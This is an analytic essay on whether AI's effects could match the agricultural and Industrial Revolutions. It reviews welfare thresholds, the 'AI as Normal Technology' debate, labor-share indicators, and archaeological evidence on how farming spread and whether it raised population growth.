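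The forum essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that both revolutions harmed the vast majority of the people they immediately affected. It doesn't dispute the long-run benefits, but points out that people alive during the transition had little reason to care about them. If AI follows the same pattern, it will also do harm before it brings long-run benefits.

The author estimates that the bad period lasted about 10,000 years for farming and closer to 100 for industry, so AI's could be much shorter. It could still be catastrophic if it included a nuclear war or biological weapons. The author gives two-to-one odds that, if superintelligent AI has led to at least a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that there was a period when it clearly did more harm than good.

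The essay's strongest argument is about timing. At first, farming brought more food, and industry brought jobs and cheap goods. The harms followed as people adjusted to the new conditions, for example by crowding into cities. If such changes usually follow this pattern, AI's usefulness today is weak evidence of what its effects will be in twenty years.

The historical claims are less well supported. Skeletons don't show that health was much worse for 10,000 years, because height was already recovering in much of Europe 6,000 years ago and stayed fairly stable in the Levant and China. There is also no good evidence that farming greatly shortened lives. According to a summary Muehlhauser quotes, life expectancy was between 20 and 30 years from prehistory until about 1500, and about half of all children in early hunter-gatherer societies died before the age of five. Such high child mortality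 makes it hard to treat foraging as a healthy starting point.

The essay also states, without a source, that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. That figure is almost certainly too high, and may include all manufacturing, much of which still took place in homes and small workshops. Most Britons also lived outside the large cities where mortality was worst. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that industrialization badly hurt a large minority while most workers gained little for decades. One commenter adds that large cities had been unhealthy since Roman times and that child labor was already normal, so some of the harms predated industrialization.

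To widen the sample beyond two cases, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. ChatGPT added writing, metalworking, and a combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. Its first account of their near-term effects left out the harms, so the author asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been net negative at first, and it gave one for each. The author admits that the question was leading, and the answers are weak evidence.

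The author acknowledges that vaccines, modern sanitation and refrigeration helped people almost immediately, and suggests that technologies that do good directly help from the start, while those that change production or coordination tend to benefit the powerful first. This is plausible, but AI doesn't fit clearly into either group, because the same system could help to design a vaccine and put a translator out of work.

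The author also admits that two or three cases make a poor base rate and that the arrival of a smarter species might be a better comparison. Britain's experience shows that output can grow for decades before most people benefit much. That is enough to reject the argument that AI must be good for people alive today because earlier technologies eventually benefited people, but it doesn't establish that harm usually comes first.

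### How much better or worse life would have to become

World life expectancy is now about 73 years. To match the 36-year gain on Muehlhauser's chart, AI would have to raise it to about 109. AI would probably have to help researchers slow aging. Curing individual diseases would not be enough, since even ending cancer would add only a few years.

Some of the other measures can't rise that much again. Roughly nine in ten people now live above the extreme poverty line, so AI could lift at most the remaining tenth above it. The share of people living in democracies also can't exceed 100%. A forecaster comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution has to predict a smaller change on these measures or find another aspect of life that still has as much room to improve.

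AI could also pass a growth threshold long before it met the one for health, income and freedom. If it raised output per worker by half while wages barely moved, as in Allen's account of Britain, most households wouldn't notice the boom that economists saw. Whether those households were better off would depend on how governments taxed and shared the gains.

The agricultural revolution sets a much lower bar than the industrial revolution, but its effect on welfare may have been negative. If that effect was a few centimeters of lost height and more childhood illness, AI could match it by making life moderately worse for several generations, which hardly anyone who compares AI with farming means. They could reply that farming also allowed many more people to live, and that if those lives were worth living, total well-being rose even as the average fell. But this reply counts the welfare of people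 who would otherwise never have existed, and many people reject that way of judging a change.

A very large harm would also count, because Karnofsky's definition depends on how significant the transition is and doesn't require it to be good. Muehlhauser explicitly includes negative changes, but he found no example of a large enough harm in recorded history. By his estimates, the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed nearly 10% of the world's population without a lasting effect on the trends he charts. The First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed about 4.1%, and growth soon resumed. He multiplies that figure by four and rounds down to get 15%, and says he would seriously worry about a lasting reversal if the death toll were higher than that. This is about 1.2 billion people at today's population. He admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

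Muehlhauser thinks a global authoritarian regime could also be bad enough to count as such a reversal, even if it killed far fewer people. His approach has a gap here, because he never says how much each of the six measures should count. He didn't need to for the Industrial Revolution, since they all rose together after 1800. But an AI-run dictatorship might keep its subjects rich and healthy for a century while denying them any political freedom, and his charts would then show two of the largest gains in history alongside one of the largest losses.

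## A change in the whole way of life

One way to avoid weighing Muehlhauser's six measures against one another is to treat them all as effects of a change in how people lived. On this view, the agricultural and industrial revolutions each replaced one kind of society with another, and this changed life expectancy, income and energy use. AI would match the revolutions if it produced a society as different from today's as a factory town was from a farming village.

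This reading is probably the closest to Karnofsky's phrase about the nature of civilization. It also fits how most people learn about the two revolutions, since schoolbooks describe people settling in villages and later moving to cities, and rarely mention growth rates.

### Four accounts of the great divides

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe introduced the term "Neolithic revolution" in the 1930s and made it famous with *Man Makes Himself* (1936). Earlier scholars had defined the Neolithic, or New Stone Age, largely by its polished stone tools. Childe thought it mattered far more that people had gained control over their food supply by growing plants and breeding animals. He chose the word "revolution" to draw a parallel with the Industrial Revolution.

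Childe took the sharp rise in Britain's population after 1750 as a sign that the Industrial Revolution was a real turning point, and he looked for similar rises in prehistory. He also described a separate "urban revolution", in which farmers' surplus came to support full-time craftsmen, priests, officials and rulers in the first cities. In southwest Asia, this happened thousands of years after farming began. People who credit the agricultural revolution with kings, taxes and writing are therefore treating two of Childe's revolutions as one.

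The economic historian Carlo Cipolla recognized only two great changes in how people lived. In *The Economic History of World Population* (1962), he argues that farming turned hunters and gatherers into farmers and shepherds, and that industry turned them into operators of machines. He later complained that historians had abused the word "revolution", and wrote that no revolution had been as dramatic as the industrial one, "except perhaps the Neolithic Revolution."

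Neither of these accounts fully explains why so many parts of life change together. Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist, offers an explanation in *Plough, Sword and Book* (1988). Farmers store food, which others can take by force, so farming societies need people to guard it. Because output grows slowly, seizing wealth is often a surer way to get rich than producing it, and warriors and priests end up ruling peasants. An industrial society depends on continued growth, which keeps changing people's jobs, so its workers need a general education and a common written language. Usually only a state can provide these for everyone.

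Gellner thought that the way people produce things creates problems that every society that produces them that way has to solve, but doesn't settle every detail of how people live. If he is right, changes in work, schooling and government all follow from the same cause, so nobody needs to add them up as separate changes.

The economist Douglass North puts more weight on property. In *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), he argues that hunters who share land with everyone else have little reason to conserve its animals, because others may kill whatever they spare. A group that can keep outsiders off its land will benefit from its own planting and herding. North calls the change to settled farming the First Economic Revolution. His Second Economic Revolution is the joining of science to technology, which he places mainly in the later 19th century, well after the British events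 of 1760 to 1830. So people who agree that there were two great breaks can still disagree about when the second happened.

### What changed

The table gives a typical picture of each kind of society.

| | Foraging | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Nearly all adults hunt, fish or gather | Most people farm, often owing rent, tax or labor | Most workers earn wages, usually away from home and by the clock |
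| Settlement | Camps that usually move | Villages, with a small share of people in towns | Mostly towns and cities |
| Family size | Widely spaced births | More births, and many early deaths | Large families at first, later about two children |
| Property | Few possessions and shared hunting grounds | Land, herds and stored grain | Machines, buildings and shares in companies |
| Power | Little formal authority | Landowners, warriors, priests and kings | National governments with many officials, and owners of businesses |

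Many societies don't fit this pattern. The peoples of North America's Pacific Northwest coast lived largely on salmon and other wild food, yet they had permanent winter villages, hereditary nobles and slaves. A society can therefore acquire much of what the table lists under farming without growing crops, which counts against a strict version of Gellner's argument.

The changes also came at different times. *A Concise History of World Population* reports that over the 19th and 20th centuries, the average number of children per woman in the West fell from five to less than two. Birth and death rates each fell from between 30 and 40 per thousand people to about 10. In England, the lasting fall in births began only in the 1870s, about forty years after the usual end date of the Industrial Revolution. Landowners dominated the British Parliament until late in the 19th century. In 1830, Britain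 had factories and crowded towns, but it did not yet have small families or a government that most adults had helped to elect.

### Irreversible, broad and extreme

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to define what makes such a change large. Their basic requirement is that it be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however much will, knowledge and resources it had. They then consider how broad the change is, meaning how many aspects of life it affects, and how extreme it is for its time.

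Farming passes the test of irreversibility because it fed many more people than foraging could. The anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore estimated in 1968 that the world had about 10 million people in 10,000 BCE, all of them foragers, and 350 million in 1500. If everyone in 1500 had tried to return to foraging, most would have starved. Individual societies could still go back, so the test makes most sense for the world as a whole. The ancestors of the Moriori, for example, came from farming societies in Polynesia, but they lived by fishing, hunting and gathering on the cold Chatham Islands, where their crops wouldn't grow.

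Electricity changed almost every part of life, while nuclear weapons affected fewer. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that trying to get rid of electricity now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Economists call it a general-purpose technology because it came to be used across most of the economy and led to further inventions.

Electricity is thus both irreversible and broad, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank it below the two revolutions only because it was less extreme. They argue that it didn't by itself change the nature of civilization as farming did, or raise measures of human well-being as dramatically as the Industrial Revolution did. This compares electricity with each revolution by a different standard, and the standard for industry relies on the statistics that this reading was supposed to treat as symptoms.

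The comparison is also somewhat unfair to electricity. Much of the growth that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone credit to the Industrial Revolution came after 1880 and relied on electric light and motors, so they are comparing part of the change with the whole. Steam's effects might look just as modest if they were separated from those of coal heating, cotton machinery and better farming.

They partly recognize this, conceding that there is no consensus that any single technology caused change on the scale of either revolution. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps together with other social changes. Later they write that plant domestication and steam power appear to have at least started the two revolutions. Both statements can be true if one technology started each revolution but many others were needed to complete it. They suggest that the difficulty may matter less for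 AI, because AI is a method that produces a cluster of technologies, such as language processing and robotic learning.

Their scale has three levels. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI also sharply changes the measures of human progress or reverses trends that seemed irreversible, a change comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for this highest level, so readers of both texts can easily confuse the terms.

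### AI that replaces human labor

The level that AI reaches may depend mostly on how much human work it replaces. Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly because of frictions. If that is all AI turns out to be, electricity and the digital computer are the right comparisons.

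Garfinkel then considers what would happen if AI eventually replaced human labor in most domains, without predicting that it will. He thinks this would probably bring a period of unusually profound change, most similar to the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. That possibility is a reason to compare AI with these two events, because farming and industry both changed what most people spent their working lives doing, and no other event changed that for so many.

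Even the closest analogue to AI, the Industrial Revolution, may be a poor one. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that it is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work. If machines replaced brain power too, it isn't clear what people would turn to. On this argument, the revolutions are evidence that societies can survive a complete change in the kind of work people do, but not that they can cope when most people's work is no longer needed.

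### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a less dramatic future in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They oppose the view that AI will soon become a superintelligence that takes over from people. But they too use the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, and the features of it they pick out are fairly radical.

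The main change in the Industrial Revolution was the automation of most physical tasks. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with people who forecast much faster AI progress, they expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks too. Machines now do vastly more physical work than people do, yet most adults still have jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will likewise have plenty left to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

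The comparison also extends to what counts as a job. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will be specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He adds that "a near-total redefinition of work has happened before", and gives the Industrial Revolution as the analogy. The original essay also mentions the revolution's harms, including rapid urban growth, harsh working conditions and inequality, and notes that socialism rose in response.

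In his slides, Narayanan writes only that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". In *Asterisk*, he and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They don't try to forecast much further. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

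Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because a new capability has little effect until people build products with it, learn to use them and reorganize their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same limits would apply even if AI capabilities kept improving quickly, so an impressive new model shouldn't by itself change anyone's mind about their thesis.

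This position is closer to Garfinkel's than the paper's title suggests. A near-total redefinition of work would be a strong candidate for a change in the whole way of life, even if it took fifty years, since the change in Britain took longer. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say they expect gradual improvement, like that from electricity or the internet, and no radical break in human history. That is compatible with a redefinition of work if it describes economic growth rather than people's work, but the two statements belong at different levels on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale.

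Narayanan and Kapoor differ from forecasters who expect faster change mainly over whether people will keep a role in most work. They accept that the result would not be normal at all if, within a decade, people were using systems that could do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and cheaper.

### Hindsight and taste

Without a unit of measurement, careful people can draw up different lists of great changes. Childe's list includes the urban revolution and Cipolla's doesn't. *Demographic Transformations in the Historical Process in the Light of Technological Development* counts three "production revolutions" (agrarian, industrial and Cybernetic). Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the IMF's magazine, counts three industrial revolutions (steam, electricity and information technology) and suggests that AI may be a fourth. Crawford, in *AI can dramatically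 expand human agency*, ranks changes that reorganize civilization above general-purpose technologies such as electric power, but presents this as part of a broad picture of history, not as a measurement.

Comparisons with AI can be just as loose. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that industrialization drove people into cities and changed their families, and presents remote work and global labor markets as a "digital migration" already under way. Working from home for a distant employer is a real change, but a much smaller one than half a country moving to town.

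*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, goes further in the same direction. It grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but says that what matters is whether AI might transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That may well be the more important question, but no evidence from 2035 could settle it to everyone's satisfaction. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone admit that claims about which AI developments would reach which level are likely to be "highly subjective and uncertain."

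### Farm work and town life

Two simple indicators, the share of people who make their living from farming and the share who live in towns, make the judgment less subjective.

Before the agricultural revolution, almost no one farmed or lived in a town. By 1500, according to Lee and DeVore, only about 1% of the world's people were still foragers. Nearly everyone else lived in a farming society, and most of them farmed, though probably fewer than one in ten lived in a town. Most of this change came from growth in the farming population rather than from foragers becoming farmers. The number of foragers fell by about two-thirds, to 3.5 million of the world's 350 million people, while the number of people in farming societies rose from almost none to more than 340 million.

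The figures for industry are better. The farming shares below are estimates by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, covering England at first and Britain later. The town shares up to 1801 are E. A. Wrigley's estimates for English towns of at least 5,000 people. The 1851 figure comes from the census of England and Wales, which defined towns differently.

| Date | Share of workers in farming | Share of people in towns |
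|---|---|---|
| About 1520 | 58% | 5% |
| 1700 | 39% | 17% |
| 1750s | 37% | 21% |
| 1801 | 32% | 28% |
| 1851 | 24% | just over 50% |
| Today | about 1% | over 80% |

Both indicators changed enormously, and a census would have been enough to track them at the time. But anyone relying only on the share of workers in farming would have dated the industrial revolution a century too early. That share fell by 19 percentage points between about 1520 and 1700, before there was a practical steam engine to drive a factory, and by only 13 points between the 1750s and 1851. Many of the people who left farming before 1700 spun, wove or made nails by hand, often in their own cottages.

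The share living in towns fits the usual dates better, since it more than doubled between the 1750s and 1851. Both changes came much later in the world as a whole. Perhaps 7% of people lived in towns in 1800, and the share didn't pass half until about 2007. Farming still employed more than 40% of the world's workers in 1991 and employs about a quarter of them today. By these measures, the change to an industrial way of life has lasted more than two centuries and isn't complete.

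The objection is partly right, because choosing a good indicator took hindsight, even though anyone can check the indicator without hindsight once it has been chosen. Nobody in 1700 had a particular reason to think that the share of people who didn't farm would later define an epoch. A forecaster who names an indicator for AI now is guessing which feature of the new society will look important later.

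### The share of work done by people

The natural candidate for AI is the share of work that people do. This could mean the share of today's tasks that people still perform. A statistician could list the tasks people were paid to do in 2022, weight each by the hours it took, and check each year how much of the total AI does without people. It could also mean whether people still have work of any kind, which is reflected in the share of adults with jobs and the share of national income that goes to labor.

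During the Industrial Revolution, machines took over most of the tasks that filled a working day in 1700, but people moved to new ones. Kishtainy describes displacement, in which machines take over tasks, and reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as those of engineers and telephone operators, as opposing effects. Reinstatement grew stronger in the later 19th century and helped raise wages.

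Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to lose most of their present tasks and find others. Garfinkel's condition, that AI replaces human labor in most domains, requires the new tasks to go to AI as well. If people's share of the tasks done in 2022 fell below half while employment stayed high, AI would have matched the industrial revolution on this measure. If employment and labor's share of income also collapsed, the change would have no precedent in either revolution.

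Current evidence shows little of either. Narayanan's slides cite estimates that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The implied gain in labor productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which is consistent with people getting about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI. These estimates are old, and use has probably grown since. They also count hours in which people worked with AI, so they give little indication of how much work AI did alone.

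More recent evidence points the same way, though not conclusively. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, that American unemployment was still under 5% and that radiologists' employment and wages were rising. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Thompson also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. That test is very demanding, because AI could do the work that fills 80% of the hours in every office job and still fail it if someone had to check the results.

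Low figures now are also weak evidence of how large the change will eventually be. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam brought most of its economic gains only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. But much of today's work is physical, and Kishtainy points out that machines would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers before they could take over everything. AI that could only do computer work could transform offices but leave many people's jobs roughly as they are.

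An indicator based on work would also miss some changes in who holds power. Suppose AI took over only a tenth of all work, but that tenth included most of what soldiers, police and tax officials do. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people could sometimes refuse. A government that no longer needed them could be very different from any in the table, even if nine-tenths of the population still went to work as before.

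## How farming replaced foraging

Archaeologists have found that people in many places took up farming separately, most of them over thousands of years, and that some later gave it up. People who compare AI with the agricultural revolution usually treat it as a single event, with foragers before it and farmers after it. But the size of the revolution depends on how much of the long transition someone chooses to measure.

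### Separate beginnings

Farming had at least eleven independent origins, and researchers have proposed several more. The table lists some of the better-known regions, with rough dates.

| Region | Early crops | Date (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | Wheat, barley, peas, lentils | 10,500 |
| Mexico | Squash, then maize | 10,000 |
| Northern China | Millet | 8,000 |
| Yangtze valley, China | Rice | 7,000 |
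| New Guinea | Bananas, taro | 7,000 |
| Eastern North America | Squash, sunflowers | 5,000 |
| West Africa | Pearl millet | 4,500 |

The case that farming began independently in different places is strongest for the Americas. The sea had cut them off from Asia, and their wild plants were different, so the first people to grow maize can't have learned from wheat farmers. Contact is harder to rule out within the Old World, but The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* lists northern China, southwest Asia's Fertile Crescent and several parts of Africa as separate places where farming began.

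As far as anyone can tell, our species lived for at least 200,000 years without farming, and then people on most continents began farming within about 6,000 years of one another. The most likely common cause is the end of the last Ice Age about 12,000 years ago, which brought a warmer, steadier climate and more carbon dioxide for plants. If that change made most of the eleven origins of farming possible, they are closer to one case than to eleven, which makes them weaker evidence that societies keep making such leaps on their own.

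### From wild harvests to domesticated crops

*Human-Plant Coevolution* describes three stages, first set out by the archaeologist David Harris. People gather wild plants, then sow and tend plants that are still wild, and finally rely on domesticated plants, which have changed genetically under cultivation.

The best record of how farming replaced foraging comes from southwest Asia. A research paper quoted by the blogger Dienekes (2008) dates the gathering of wild cereals at Ohalo II, a camp beside the Sea of Galilee, to 23,000 years ago. It dates the first cultivation of wild plants to between 13,000 and 12,500 years ago, though many archaeologists prefer a date nearer 11,500. Clearly domesticated wheat and barley appear about 10,500 years ago, and people began herding sheep and goats around the same time. By about 9,000 years ago, villages across much of the region lived mainly on crops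 and herds.

Archaeologists can follow the last stage in plant remains. An ear of wild wheat shatters when ripe, and its seeds fall to the ground. A few mutant plants hold on to their seeds, which is a handicap in the wild. But a farmer who cuts ripe ears with a sickle loses the fallen seeds and carries home those still attached, so the mutants make up a larger share of what she sows next year. A seed that drops on its own leaves a smooth scar on the chaff, while one that is threshed loose leaves a torn scar. Researchers can count these scars at sites of different ages to track how quickly the mutants took over. They also measure charred grains, because seeds grew larger under cultivation.

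According to the paper that Dienekes quotes, non-shattering cereals took more than 3,000 years to replace the wild type. A simple calculation shows how slow that is. Suppose non-shattering plants contribute (1 + a) times as many plants to the next year's crop as shattering ones do. The ratio R of non-shattering to shattering plants then grows by that factor every year:

R(t) = R(0) × (1 + a)^t

For the mutants to go from 1% of the field to 99%, the ratio of mutants to other plants (R) has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. If this takes 3,000 years, the yearly growth rate of R (a) is only about 0.3%. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies concluded from experiments with wild cereals, published in 1990, that the change could take fewer than ten human generations. Over 250 years, or about ten generations, a would be about 3.7%, twelve times as high.

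The slow pace seems to have been normal. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, compared crops from several parts of the world. Most traits took centuries to millennia to change, at similar rates in different regions, though non-shattering ears generally evolved faster than larger seeds.

Early farmers may have harvested in ways that gave the non-shattering mutants little advantage. If people picked ears before they were ripe, both kinds of plant still held their seeds. If they beat ripe ears over a basket, they collected more seed from the plants that shattered easily. After a bad year, they may also have restocked their fields with wild seed, undoing earlier changes.

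Domestication in southwest Asia took place in several areas rather than spreading from one. *Early agricultural pathways* finds that people domesticated crops slowly in different places around the region, and that the process began in some of them before it began in the supposed core area.

*Evolution of crop phenotypic spaces through domestication*, published in February 2026, adds to the evidence that unrelated plants responded to domestication in similar ways. It compares 13 crops from around the world and finds that 82% of the possible pairs share at least one trait associated with domestication. Maize and tomatoes share seven, while African rice and eggplants share none. More traits recur in three or more crops than expected by chance. Five of the 13 crops are grasses, which tend to change in similar ways, so the sample somewhat favors this result. Still, the result helps explain how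 farming could arise repeatedly without anyone spreading the idea.

### A little farming and a lot of foraging

People often still got most of their food from the wild after they had domesticated crops. The archaeologist Bruce Smith called this "low-level food production" and argued that it was a stable way of life that some societies kept up for thousands of years. In Mexico, people were growing maize about 9,000 years ago, but permanent farming villages became common only about 4,000 years ago.

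Eastern North America took almost as long. According to *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication*, people there were growing a group of crops by about 3,800 years ago, including sunflowers, bottle gourds, goosefoot and a native grass called little barley. They still hunted and gathered nuts. Maize became a staple only about 1,100 years ago, some 4,000 years after the region's first domesticated plants. Farmers later stopped growing little barley and many other early crops.

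Some societies gave up farming, or much of it. Farmers brought cereals to Britain about 6,000 years ago, but Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that people across much of the island largely stopped growing them within several centuries. They herded cattle and gathered hazelnuts instead, and cereals became important again only in the Bronze Age. Other archaeologists dispute how complete the change was. The Cheyenne of the North American plains are a better-documented case. They left their farming villages in the 18th century to hunt bison on horseback.

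These cases complicate Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test of irreversibility. For thousands of years a group of farmers could still return to foraging, so someone applying the test in southwest Asia 10,000 years ago would probably have wrongly concluded that the change was reversible.

### Counting people with radiocarbon dates

To find out whether farming made populations grow, researchers often use radiocarbon dates to estimate the numbers of people who left no records. Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal, bone or nutshell from how much remains. More people light more fires and eat more meals, so they leave more material to date.

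Each radiocarbon measurement gives a probability for each year in a range. Researchers add up these probabilities for thousands of samples from a region, and the resulting curve rises in periods from which many samples survive. The curve shows changes in the relative size of a population, but doesn't show how many people there were.

Older material is more likely to have rotted or washed away. A standard correction puts the amount expected to survive from t years ago in proportion to:

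(t + 2,176.4)^(−1.39)

By this formula, material from 13,000 years ago is about 42% as likely to survive as material from 6,000 years ago. Without the correction, a population that grew 0.041% a year over those 7,000 years would seem to have grown about 0.053% a year.

Archaeologists study some sites far more than others. Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes how one team removed duplicate dates from single sites so that a heavily sampled village would not look like a population boom.

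A bigger difficulty is that people changed how they lived when they took up farming. A family that moves camp ten times a year may leave ten hearths, while a settled family leaves one. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* estimates that farming sites held two to eight times as many people as foraging sites, so the same number of dated sites could represent a much larger population. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano says he does not trust radiocarbon counts to track changes in growth for this reason, though he would like to hear from someone who knows the techniques.

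### Whether farming made populations grow faster

In *When the world's population took off* (2011), the demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared burials from before and after the start of farming. He measured the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 in 133 cemeteries in the northern hemisphere, according to the science writer Razib Khan in *A world full of children*. That share depends mainly on how many children are born, rather than how many die, because a population with many births contains many young people. The share rose abruptly with farming, and Bocquet-Appel estimated that women had about two more children each. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a much larger rise in the Levant, from 4.5 births per woman to 10.

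In 2011, Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain looked for evidence in DNA that populations grew faster after farming began. They used 425 samples of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. Any two people's maternal lines meet in a common ancestor, who tends to be fewer generations back if the population was small. Researchers can therefore estimate a population's size at different times from how often the lines meet. The team separated lineages associated with farmers from those associated with foragers. Khan reports in *Europeans as Middle Eastern farmers* that they found populations grew five times as fast after the invention of farming as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers.

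The African results are the most persuasive. The anthropologist John Hawks (2011), in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, quotes the finding that West African growth began about 4,600 years ago, close to the start of farming there, while forager lineages in southern Africa showed no growth in 20,000 years. That date is uncertain, however, with a range of 3,000 to 10,000 years ago. Hawks also doubts the European result, because the ancestors of many living Europeans were in West Asia at the time, and their DNA may reflect what happened there. The choice of lineages could also exaggerate the contrast between farmers and foragers, since the lineages that scholars associate with farming are partly the ones that became common afterward.

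The main challenge comes from Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016). They summed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived entirely by foraging during the period studied. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. They found similar long-run rates in Australia, in North America as a whole and in Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm. They conclude that farming did not raise the long-term growth rate, and suggest that climate or human biology kept it near 0.04% everywhere. The anthropologist Robert Bettinger endorsed the finding in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016).

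Calculations by Zahid and colleagues help reconcile slow population growth with the cemetery evidence of higher fertility. With death rates like those of modern hunter-gatherers, women would need 4.11 births each for the population to grow by 0.04% a year. Raising that by 1%, to 4.15, would double the growth rate. Two extra births per woman would produce growth of about 1.6% a year if nothing else changed, and five million people would become eight billion in less than 500 years. This didn't happen, so deaths must soon have risen almost as much as births, which would have kept growth slow despite a large rise in fertility. Skeletons reveal the extra births more clearly than the extra deaths.

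Averages over thousands of years can also hide a boom. Suppose farming arrives in a valley and the population rises fivefold in 400 years, then stays level for another 3,600. Its growth averages 0.04% a year over the 4,000 years, the same as if foragers had grown steadily at that rate throughout. But during the first 400 years, the farming population grew ten times as fast. Europe's record looks more like this than like steady growth. Parkinson and colleagues find a population rise in the central Mediterranean that peaked only about 600 years after farming arrived, and *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports that collapses followed the first booms in many regions.

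Slow average growth among foragers can also be misleading. Living and recently studied groups have often grown by 1–3% a year, which would turn 100 people into billions in under 2,000 years if it continued. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) use a simulation to explain why the long-run average is so much lower. They simulated a population that rose and crashed every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and built a radiocarbon curve. The curve missed the cycles and followed only the long-run average, which depended on how much food the environment provided. Real foragers had such crashes too. Tax records from northern Finland show that the number of Sámi taxpayers grew quickly and then collapsed between 1645 and 1655, amid complaints about scarce game and hunger.

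If that is right, foragers in Wyoming and Colorado may have increased because a better climate raised the number of people the land could feed. Farmers could raise that limit themselves by clearing and planting more land, so the same average growth would have different causes and prospects. Zahid and colleagues' curve is consistent with this, since it levels off and then declines between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago. They leave this period out of their growth estimate, and including it would have made the foragers' growth look slower. They suggest that growth may have slowed or people may have moved away, and note that the rest of the continent shows no such decline.

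The evidence therefore still suggests that farming greatly increased how many people a region could support. It gives less support to measuring that effect by a jump in the world's average growth rate. Kremer's estimates show that rate jumping at least fiftyfold around 10,000 BCE, when almost everyone was still a forager. If forager populations were also growing at 0.04% a year then, some of the jump came from the warmer climate. Population growth may even have encouraged farming in some places. Archaeology Magazine's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes an analysis of more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates, which found that the population of eastern North America nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago, almost 2,000 years before anyone there domesticated a plant.

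### What an hour of farming produced

The obvious explanation for farming is that it was an easier way to get food. The economist Samuel Bowles, in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), tested this by estimating how many calories people obtained per hour of work. He used data on recent foragers and on farmers with hand tools and plenty of land. For the farmers, the basic calculation is:

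calories per hour = (K × f × c) / (H × (p + s))

K is the harvest in kilograms, f is the share that people can eat after processing, and c is the number of calories in a kilogram of food. H is the hours of work in the field, p is the hours spent on jobs such as husking and grinding for each hour in the field, and s allows for grain that people keep as seed or lose in storage. If a fifth of the harvest goes to seed and pests, farmers must grow 1.25 kilograms for every kilogram they keep to eat, so s is 1.25. If processing takes as long as field work, p is 1. Together, these values mean that each hour in the field counts as 2.25 hours of work.

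Farmers obtained an average of 1,041 kilocalories per hour and foragers 1,662, so farming was 63% as productive. Bowles then adjusted for the months farmers had to wait for their food and the risk that the few crops they depended on would all fail in the same year. These adjustments reduced farming's productivity to 58% or 59% of foraging's.

The true gap between foragers' and farmers' returns may have been wider. The farmers in Bowles's data had metal tools and crops improved by thousands of years of selection, whereas most recent foragers live on land that farmers didn't want. About 46% of a harvest of wild einkorn wheat is edible, compared with 76% for the modern domesticated kind. Land was more abundant in early times, which could bias the figures the other way, so Bowles raised the farmers' returns by 8%.

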